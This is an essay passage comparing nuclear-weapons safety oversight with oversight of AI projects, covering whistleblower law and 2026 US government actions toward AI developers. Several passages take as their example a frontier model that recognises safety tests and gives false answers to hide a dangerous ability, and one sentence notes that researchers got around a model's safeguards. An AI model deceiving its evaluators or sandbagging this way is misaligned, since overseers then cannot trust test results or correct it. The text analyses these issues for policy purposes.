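The commanders of the nuclear arsenal had a harder task than Rickover's engineers. Political leaders wanted the weapons to always work at a moment's notice and never go off by accident or without permission. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan examined how well the commands met both demands. He concluded that they did worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected, a verdict the blogger Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Sagan blamed the failings on the inherent limits of organisations, not incompetence.

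Sagan's conference abstract *Limits of safety* gives three reasons for these limits: backup devices may share a hidden weakness, a failure in one system can spread quickly to others, and people with careers and budgets to protect do not learn freely from near-accidents. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) recounts Sagan's discovery that the Air Force had an Atlas missile ready for a test launch at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California when the Cuban missile crisis began in 1962. The Air Force put nuclear warheads on other missiles there, then went ahead with the test at the height of the crisis, although Soviet observers might have mistaken it for an attack.

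In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion negligible, and a briefer told President Eisenhower that it "approaches zero". Both assurances appear in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), along with a more cautious 1959 study from Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American bombs. The armed services were reluctant to provide accident data for the study, which recommended that the Pentagon report every accident to the Atomic Energy Commission.

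In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The break-up pulled out the first bomb's safety pins and started its detonation sequence, but a switch in the "safe" position stopped the sequence. The second bomb fell without a working parachute. The impact turned the bomb's switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts needed for detonation.

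An official could fairly say that the first bomb's switch had worked as designed. But the same type of switch had failed in other incidents, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later said the country had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance". Sagan's argument about self-interest helps explain why a command might prefer the more comforting account, that the switch worked.

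Ten years before the January 1968 accident at Thule, Greenland, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission warned that crashes involving a new type of bomb could scatter plutonium. This happened at Palomares, Spain, in 1966, and again at Thule, where a B-52 carrying four bombs crashed near the American base. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on airborne alert the next day. Some of the bomber crews had been watching the Thule radar in case a Soviet attack destroyed it. Sagan pointed out that a crash that knocked out the radar could itself have been mistaken for an attack.

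The Air Force also protected its reputation after a Titan II missile exploded near Damascus, Arkansas, in 1980. A repairman had dropped a socket that pierced the fuel tank. In *On the Brink*, a review of a history of the accident in The American Scholar, Sagan writes that the Air Force blamed an airman who had died of his injuries, claiming that nobody had ordered him to switch on a fan. The airman's surviving colleague disputed this. The Secretary of the Air Force told reporters that the Titan was a perfectly safe system.

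### Resistance to locks

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The idea gained support after members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured bases in Europe around the end of 1960. They saw an allied pilot sitting in a plane loaded with nuclear weapons, with one young American sentry to prevent an unauthorised take-off. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first.

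President Kennedy overruled them. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, including those in American hands. The papers released as *NSAM 160* list the purposes such a lock might serve: stopping a single psychotic individual, guaranteeing American control over weapons based with allies, or preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces at a time of high tension. Twelve years later, a Defense Secretary discovered that many weapons still had no lock, and the military needed about two more years to install the rest.

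The Air Force also weakened a similar safeguard on its Minuteman missiles at home. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, writes that until 1977 the code that unlocked them was eight zeros, which every crew knew. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to launch or enable a missile. But there is strong evidence for Blair's account, because a 1973 manual required crews to keep the switches at 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist included no step for changing them. The Air Force introduced real codes when it wanted to save money by letting one of the two crew members sleep on duty, so the improvement owed as much to staffing as to concern about safety.

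### The Drell panel

In 1990 Congress asked three physicists with security clearances to examine the safety of the arsenal. Sidney Drell of Stanford led the panel, and the other members were Charles Townes of Berkeley and John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. The House Armed Services Committee published their findings as *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). The findings included a classified section on individual weapons.

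The panel found that serious problems had gone unaddressed for at least a decade. In 1973 engineers had identified ways to make the weapons safer, but modifications did not begin until 1984. By 1990 only about half of the stockpile had modern electrical safety systems, and only a quarter had explosives that were unlikely to detonate in a fire or crash. The services had given priority to new weapons and to range and explosive power.

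The SRAM-A, a missile carried by bombers on alert, shows how little effect internal warnings could have. From 1974, experts warned repeatedly that an aircraft fire might scatter the missile's plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The Air Force kept the SRAM-A on alert until June 1990, when the Secretary of Defense withdrew it after the concerns became public. The end of the Cold War had also made the missile easier to give up.

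Part of the problem was that the reviewers were not independent. The armed service that would use a weapon always chaired the two main groups that reviewed its safety, and most members usually reported to that service. The panel proposed "Red Teams" whose members had not worked on the weapon and who could take disputes to the secretaries of defense and energy. It also wanted designers to prove that a weapon was safe, rather than rely on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

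Even a good design depended on assumptions that needed checking. The official standard allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance that an accident would set off a weapon. The modern safety system met it with two switches, called strong links, each with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing:

chance that both fail = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

This holds only if the switches fail independently. If one hidden flaw would defeat both in one accident out of 10,000, the risk would be about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. The designers reduced this danger by making one switch respond to a code and the other to the motion of flight, but outsiders should still test claims of independence because of the shared weaknesses Sagan warned about.

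The navy ran SUBSAFE, but it made a very different trade-off with its own missiles when safety would have reduced their performance. In 1983 it chose a more sensitive explosive for the Trident II missile's warheads, which sit close to a rocket motor whose fuel can detonate. The safer explosive would have meant giving up one warhead in eight, some explosive power or perhaps a tenth of the range, and the navy had judged the safety benefit insignificant.

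Drell and colleagues also praised the "extreme care and high professionalism" of the services in managing deployed weapons, and noted that no accident had scattered plutonium since 1968. According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the government later resolved most of the panel's concerns, partly by retiring older weapons. The group campaigns for disarmament, so it had little reason to flatter the government. A few outsiders with security clearances and backing from Congress had helped fix problems that insiders had known about for years, without publishing any weapon designs.

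### Which conditions an AI project would share

| Feature | Naval Reactors | SUBSAFE | Nuclear arsenal | Threatened AI project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but better computer models revealed new risks | No comparable theory |
| Stable design | Yes, for decades | Yes, for decades | Less so, especially in the 1950s and 1960s | No |
| Independent technical authority | Strong | Strong | Partial | Only if its founders create one |
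| Cleared outside review | Advisory | Some, through Congress | Occasional, but effective | Only if its leaders or Congress insist |
| Time pressure | High at first, lower later | Usually low | High, with weapons on constant alert | High |

A threatened AI project would lack a well-understood technology and a stable design, two conditions that a government cannot create by order. SUBSAFE inspectors can check a weld against a standard that engineers know to be adequate. An AI project could demand signed records of its training data, tests and access to model weights, and those records would help against theft, sabotage and carelessness. But nobody has a set of requirements that would guarantee the safety of a new frontier model, so even a highly disciplined project might comply perfectly with inadequate rules. The Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear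 war* expresses doubt that the Pentagon would give up complex technology whose safety nobody can assure, even in its most important nuclear systems.

The government could give the project an independent technical authority from its first day by appointing a long-serving safety chief with a separate budget and the power to stop a training run. It could also admit cleared outside reviewers, as Congress did with the arsenal. Neither step requires the project to tell foreign rivals how its models work, but officials in a hurry may see both as sources of delay.

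A project can maintain safety discipline under time pressure. Rickover's first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, sailed less than seven years after the program began, during an arms race. But Rickover could test a reactor on land first and spend years training crews. An AI project that expected an attack or a rival's breakthrough within months would be more like the bomber force, whose commanders repeatedly accepted known risks to keep their weapons ready.

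### What secret programs leave out of view

Any comparison of this kind suffers from selection bias, because people learn about secret failures late and choose successful programs as models. The detailed Sandia report on Goldsboro did not become public until 2014. *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014) notes that some 1,200 nuclear weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, and that secrecy kept even presidents and defense secretaries from knowing the full extent of the danger.

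NASA and the Columbia board chose the navy's programs because of their good records. Studying only successful programs cannot show which features made them succeed, since failed programs may have shared some of those features. The Soviet navy also ran nuclear submarines in secret under military command, and it had several serious reactor accidents, including one aboard K-19 in 1961 that killed eight sailors within weeks. Secrecy and military command therefore cannot explain why the American navy did so much better.

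The evidence can also be biased towards making an organisation look unsafe. Sagan looked for near-accidents, and an organisation that records every small fault may look worse than one that records none. Blair's 2015 paper cites a list, obtained through a freedom of information request, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. Some were deliberate violations of safety rules, but others were mechanical failures that a careful organisation should report.

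The nuclear navy's main claims are probably reliable, because it would struggle to hide the loss of a submarine, or a large release of radiation in one of the many foreign ports its ships visit. Near-accidents would be much easier to hide. An AI project's failures could be even easier to hide, since a model that fails a safety test in a classified facility leaves no wreckage or radiation for outsiders to find.

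## Legal analysis: whistleblowing and internal dissent in classified work

When a model fails a safety test in a closed facility, outsiders may learn of it only from someone who saw the result. Suppose an engineer discovers that a frontier model can recognise safety tests and gives false answers to hide a dangerous ability. She tells her managers, but they keep training it. What she can safely do next depends on who employs her and whether the test result is classified.

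### The engineer in a private company

The most relevant law is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or have begun a training run that large. Some of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known developers above the computing threshold in January 2026, and only OpenAI as large. An engineer at another company might have only California's general labour law to rely on.

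Her discovery may count as a "critical safety incident". The law's definition includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The discovery could therefore qualify if the model hid its knowledge of bioweapons in an ordinary test of its abilities, but not if the testers had designed the test to see whether it would lie.

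A company must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Managers who miss a deadline break the law, and any employee may report them to a government agency. Employees may also report a company that makes materially misleading claims about how it manages catastrophic risks.

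Fewer people are protected when they warn about a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law. SB 53 protects these warnings only when they come from staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this probably includes most employees who work on safety, but courts may have to decide. They also need reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which is hard to judge from a strange test result. New York protects warnings about significant harm to even one person.

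California's SB 53 lets employees take a warning to a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, the state attorney general or a "federal authority", a term that may not include members of Congress. A large developer must also give employees an anonymous internal channel, update those who use it every month and share reports with its directors every quarter. The law does not explicitly protect employees who tell the public. It also does not protect contractors, whom companies often hire to test their models. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

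If the company fires her, she can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. The state can also fine the company up to $10,000, a small amount for a large developer.

The company might sue a whistleblower for revealing trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives her immunity if she tells an official or a lawyer in confidence in order to report a suspected violation of the law, but it may not help if she reports a danger that breaks no law. She could also lose a lot of money. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

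### The missing federal law

No federal law specifically protected AI whistleblowers in private companies when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed the proposals in August 2026. They considered U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley's bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the strongest. It would protect people who report a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, a description that fits the engineer's managers well. The bill has no 50-death threshold and covers independent contractors and former staff.

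Under the bill, the engineer could go to a regulator, the police, any member of Congress or a suitable person inside the company. If the company retaliated, she could complain to the Labor Department, and take the case to a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. She could win her job back with double back pay, and she could not sign away these rights in an employment contract.

The bill had not moved since it was referred to a committee in May 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In mid-October, the defence bill still had separate House and Senate committee versions, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

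Congress could also weaken the existing protections. A House proposal reported in June would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Depending on the final wording, either could remove some of SB 53's protections.

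Even Grassley's bill would give the engineer little protection once her work became classified. It protects only a "lawful act" and does not mention classified information, so it would not excuse an illegal disclosure. Its definition of an employer does not mention federal agencies, and courts usually assume that a law does not bind the government unless it says so.

SB 53 would start to lose force before a full takeover. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A classified contract could therefore remove some of the rights that staff have to report dangers.

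### The engineer in a classified program

Suppose the government now classifies the model and its test results. Under the Espionage Act, the engineer risks up to ten years in prison on each count if she willfully gives national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it, such as a journalist or an AI safety researcher without a clearance. The act has no exception for exposing danger or wrongdoing, and courts have not let defendants argue that a disclosure served the public. Even her lawyer may need a clearance to hear the details.

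The engineer can still report the problem through official channels, but her protection depends on which agency runs the program. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most civilian federal employees who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. If she became a Department of Energy employee, she could take classified evidence to its inspector general, who investigates misconduct there, or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal staff. She could also take some classified information to Congress if it did not come from an intelligence agency or reveal intelligence sources and methods. A takeover could improve her position in this respect, because she would no longer have to show that a disaster might harm more than 50 people.

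If the NSA ran the program, she would lose this protection. The act excludes the NSA, the CIA and other intelligence agencies, and a president can exclude any other unit whose main function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

Intelligence staff have a separate route to Congress under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. The engineer would take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the complaint went to the inspector general for all the intelligence agencies, the director of national intelligence sends it instead, within the same seven days. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the engineer may approach the committees herself, but she must first notify the agency's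 head and follow instructions for doing so securely. An urgent concern can be a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. Her managers could say that a dispute over how much risk to accept from a deceptive model is a policy difference and therefore doesn't qualify.

Despite its name, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not protect anyone from retaliation. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19 added that protection in 2012, and Congress put similar protections into law in 2014. The executive branch enforces them itself. An employee who loses an appeal within the agency can ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy.

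As Hastings-Woodhouse explains, the defence law for 2013 began a pilot program to protect contractors who report dangers to public health or safety, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. These contractors can complain to an inspector general and later sue in federal court. But the law exempts intelligence agencies and the work contractors do for them. Congress gave intelligence contractors separate protection in 2018, without an ordinary right to sue.

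| Engineer's position | Whom she may tell | Where she can challenge retaliation | What she risks by telling others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company, unclassified work | Managers, state attorney general, federal authorities | State court | Her job, a lawsuit |
| Defence contractor outside intelligence | Managers, inspector general, Congress (with a secure route for secrets) | Inspector general, then federal court | Her clearance, prison |
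| Federal employee outside intelligence | Managers, inspector general, Special Counsel, Congress for some secrets | Special Counsel, an employment board, then a federal appeals court | Her clearance, prison |
| Intelligence employee or contractor | Managers, inspector general, intelligence committees by the set route | Her agency, then a panel that can only advise | Her clearance, prison |

### Losing a clearance

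Managers can keep a troublesome employee out of classified work without firing her if they can get her clearance suspended. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), a labourer at a submarine base lost his job after the navy denied him a clearance over past convictions and a drinking problem. The Supreme Court held that the board which hears federal employment appeals could not review the navy's reasons for the denial, only matters such as whether the navy had followed the right procedure. Later courts applied the rule to employees who said they had lost their clearances for whistleblowing, including in Hesse v. Department of State (2000).

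The engineer's managers might report that she had opened files outside her compartment, which could be true if she was trying to find out why the model's output was deceptive. The security office would suspend her clearance while it investigated. Without a clearance she could not enter the building to do her job, and her employer would dismiss her for that reason.

The 2014 law forbids agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure, and a successful appeal can bring up to $300,000 in compensatory damages. But the agency needs to show only that it would more likely than not have made the same decision without the disclosure, and reviewers must give "the utmost deference" to its assessment of the security threat. Under SB 53, a company has to meet a much higher standard of proof, in front of an independent judge. The engineer could still bring some constitutional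 claims, but the 2014 law gives her no right to sue over the merits of the clearance decision.

### Drake, Snowden and the 2019 complaint

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, tried the official channels first. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, he told his superiors, congressional investigators and the Pentagon's inspector general that the agency was wasting money on Trailblazer, a surveillance program, and had rejected a cheaper alternative with better privacy protections. The inspector general's report of December 2004 supported much of the complaint about waste. Drake later contacted a reporter at the Baltimore Sun and says he gave her only unclassified information.

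The FBI searched Drake's home in 2007. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten crimes that carried up to 35 years in prison, including five Espionage Act counts for keeping documents. The case collapsed the next year, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorized use of a computer, and received a year's probation. Since he had also gone to the press, his prosecution does not show that reporting to an inspector general is dangerous in itself. But in 2007 the FBI also searched the homes of four people who had signed the complaint to the inspector general, and prosecutors never charged any of them.

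In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a huge collection of classified documents, some of which showed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Snowden says he had raised concerns with colleagues and supervisors. The NSA says it found only an email in which he asked about legal authorities. At the time, Directive 19 protected contractors' clearances from retaliation but not their jobs. Prosecutors charged him with theft and two Espionage Act offences, and he has lived in Russia since.

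A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorized the bulk phone records program that Edward Snowden exposed, and Congress ended the program in that form the same year. But many of the documents he leaked concerned spying on foreign targets, which the law allowed, and American officials say the leak did serious damage. An AI engineer who released a model's technical records to prove that the model was dangerous could likewise help a rival copy it.

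The 2019 complaint is the best test of the 1998 act. On August 12, an intelligence official reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political opponent. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, judged the complaint credible and urgent within the 14 days the act allowed him. The acting director of national intelligence then had seven days to forward it to Congress, but did not. The Justice Department had advised him that the complaint was not an "urgent concern" because the president's conduct was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority.

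Inspector General Atkinson told the House intelligence committee that a complaint existed but did not disclose its contents. After a public row, Congress received it on September 25, about six weeks after the official filed it. The government did not prosecute the official, and the complaint led to Trump's impeachment. The complaint channel worked only because Atkinson told Congress that the administration was withholding the complaint, and Trump dismissed him in April 2020.

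### Monitoring after Snowden

The government had begun building insider-threat programs in 2011, after an army analyst gave secret files to WikiLeaks, and Snowden's leak made them more urgent. Anne Neuberger, who became the NSA's chief risk officer after the leak, told Tschirhart and Stockton that the agency responded by treating every member of staff as a possible risk and watching for unusual behaviour. Two authorized people had to approve decisions about sensitive data or high-risk tasks, and independent auditors looked for breaches of the security rules.

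These measures would make sabotage and theft harder, and some could also make AI development more careful. A two-person rule might stop one reckless manager from giving a model dangerous permissions. Detailed logs could later prove that the engineer's managers had read her warning.

However, someone collecting evidence for an inspector general can look much like a spy. The engineer might search for old test results, copy records or contact people outside her team. Monitoring staff could notice before she had decided whether to complain, and the agency might then suspend her clearance for reasons unrelated to her warning.

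Monitoring can also expose people who are using the proper channels. In letters sent in 2014 and made public in 2018, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies told Congress that CIA security staff had come across emails about whistleblower complaints while routinely monitoring government computers. The emails were between congressional staff and the official in charge of whistleblowing. The letters do not show that anyone kept quiet as a result, though people who stay silent rarely leave evidence. But an ordinary engineer has good reason to doubt that she can email Congress privately if the official who protects whistleblowers cannot.

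### Dissent channels

The engineer may think that her managers have misread the test without wanting to accuse anyone of wrongdoing. She could use a dissent channel, but it may not require anyone to resolve the dispute, and her objection may not reach the person in charge, as happened with Szilard's petition.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dissent process that leads to a decision and is modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Differing Professional Opinions process. A three-person panel reviews each technical objection. Ideally, its members understand the subject and are outside the objector's chain of command. The objector can stay anonymous by having a surrogate present the case, and can appeal the decision.

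In an AI project, the panel could rerun the engineer's tests and examine the model itself. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing the panel's members from an internal audit team and opening the process to contractors. Anonymity would be harder to preserve, because if compartmentalization had limited the result to five people, a surrogate would not conceal her identity for long.

Fear of retaliation has often kept people from using dissent channels, and agencies have occasionally retaliated despite their own rules. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, reports that the Office of Special Counsel has called the legal protection for people who use these channels "untested". The difficulty is probably that whistleblower law protects people who disclose evidence of wrongdoing or danger, while many dissents express only professional disagreement. The group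 wants Congress to add dissent channels to the Whistleblower Protection Act.

Even then, the engineer might have to show a "substantial and specific" danger. Hastings-Woodhouse worries that this is hard to prove for AI because experts disagree about the risks and their timing. One proposal would instead protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Sayidali and colleagues are less worried, because courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. In 2004 the chief of the US Park Police lost her job after telling a newspaper that staff shortages made the parks less safe. An appeals court agreed in 2010 that she had disclosed a substantial and specific danger, and she returned to work the next year. But the information was not classified, and the danger was much easier for a judge to understand than the danger from a deceptive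 AI.

### Whether confidential channels are enough

Supporters of secrecy can argue that an engineer who objects to a classified project does not need to go to the press. An inspector general can demand documents and question staff, and legislators can hold closed hearings and cut the project's budget. A journalist can do none of this, and a rival might learn from a published story how to build the model. The Drell panel's work on the nuclear arsenal is a precedent for this kind of official review.

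California's alternative is not clearly stronger. LawAI points out that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law. A well-run inspector general's office inside a classified program could be more useful to the engineer than either state office.

But it would need people who could tell a deceptive model from a faulty test. It would also need to act quickly, since even a complaint that meets every deadline in the 1998 act can take three weeks to reach Congress while training continues. And it would need independence from a president who might want the project to go faster. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

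Cleared legislators can also know about a problem without being able to stop it. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, knew about the NSA's phone records program years before Snowden's leak. He warned publicly that the government's interpretation of the law would shock Americans, but secrecy rules kept him from describing it. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their own chamber can punish them for revealing secrets. At an open hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". The program ended only after Snowden's leak made it public.

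An AI danger might be easier to handle in secret than a surveillance program that most of the committee supported, because legislators of both parties would presumably want to know if a model was deceiving its testers. Several independent channels would also help. Suppose the engineer has a 0.9 chance of reporting her discovery, an inspector has a 0.7 chance of understanding it, and officials have a 0.7 chance of passing it on. The chance that it reaches Congress is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.44. A second, independent route with the same odds, such as a panel of cleared scientists who report directly to Congress, would raise this to 0.9 × (1 − 0.51²), or about 0.67. But if monitoring and the fear of losing her clearance cut the chance that she reports it to 0.6, the chance of reaching Congress would fall back to about 0.44, even with two routes.

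## Current events: how far military and intelligence agencies have moved in

Most staff at American AI companies do not yet work under the secrecy rules of a classified program. But in 2026 the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the NSA each began to influence decisions that developers used to make alone. Some of their actions had legal force, some were requests, and the public knows about several only through anonymous sources.

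### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The year's first conflict was over what the armed forces could do with a model they were already using. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

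On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. President Trump had also told all federal agencies to cut ties with the company, according to MeriTalk.

The courts have split over the designation, which Hegseth made under two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under one of them. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from any business with the company. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

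On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's warning that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not ruled on that request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

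The Pentagon stopped using Claude, which is almost the opposite of taking over its development. Neither designation required Anthropic to change Claude, hand over its weights or let officials into its offices. But Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and a company that depended more on military contracts might have given in.

Both sides claimed to be acting out of caution. Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon feared that Anthropic's restrictions would make the model unreliable. An agency that controlled development could have settled this disagreement in its favour without persuading a supplier or a judge.

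### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet that threshold, after consulting several other officials. Developers learn the results only "as appropriate".

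Companies cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The article quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group. He objected that a developer can still be labeled if it declines the program, and cannot see or contest the test behind the label.

A developer may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and may help choose those partners. Under the order, nothing in this section authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. That clause limits only how officials can use this section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used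 one of them ten days later.

Competition with China made the order weaker. An earlier version would have allowed a 90-day preview period, but Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the change because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. In this case, fear of a rival limited state control, which is the opposite of what some theories predict.

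The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that companies that volunteer for oversight may face probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results. It warns that collecting such sensitive details in federal systems could attract malicious actors. Even voluntary oversight could therefore create a new target for spies, although a much smaller one than a single national project would.

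### Eighteen days of export controls

The year's strongest government order to an AI company came from a civilian agency, the Commerce Department. On June 12 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

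The letter reportedly followed a warning from another American company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could then use abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other AI models.

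On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule for Mythos 5. It ended the controls altogether on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. The Commerce Department had previously held that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, was not an export, and a bill in Congress would have given it power over remote access. The letter seemed to depend on the department already having this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The controls ended within weeks, leaving a court little time to rule on these questions.

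The government did not publish the letter. The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters of this kind about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Because nobody outside the government could read its reasons, some observers wondered whether it had singled out Anthropic over the Pentagon dispute.

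The episode probably changed how other companies understood the word "voluntary". On June 26 another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had shared the partners' names with officials. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9. Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model that month. These companies may have wanted the government's help, but they had also just seen it take a competitor's best models off the market.

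### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework with developers. They met the deadline, and on August 4 the White House went through the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The White House did not plan to make the document public.

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft, so the companies with the most at stake helped shape rules that their smaller competitors might not be able to read.

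The public knows about the framework's contents only through leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but that it does not clearly define either condition. It apparently excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and therefore the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Officials from several agencies would carry out each review.

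Under one reported rule, a model under review would stay in a high-security environment that logged all access, and employees "would be limited from accessing" it. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the government would have some say over how a company used an unreleased model internally, which many earlier proposals for regulating AI had overlooked. The rule could make development more careful by stopping a company from relying on a powerful model before outsiders had examined it. But officials reportedly asked for models that were nearly ready to launch, so staff could already have been using them for months.

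### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton oversees all the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so choosing him gave them a leading role in AI policy. A president cannot give a task force legal power over private companies merely by creating it, but its members can still use the powers of their own departments.

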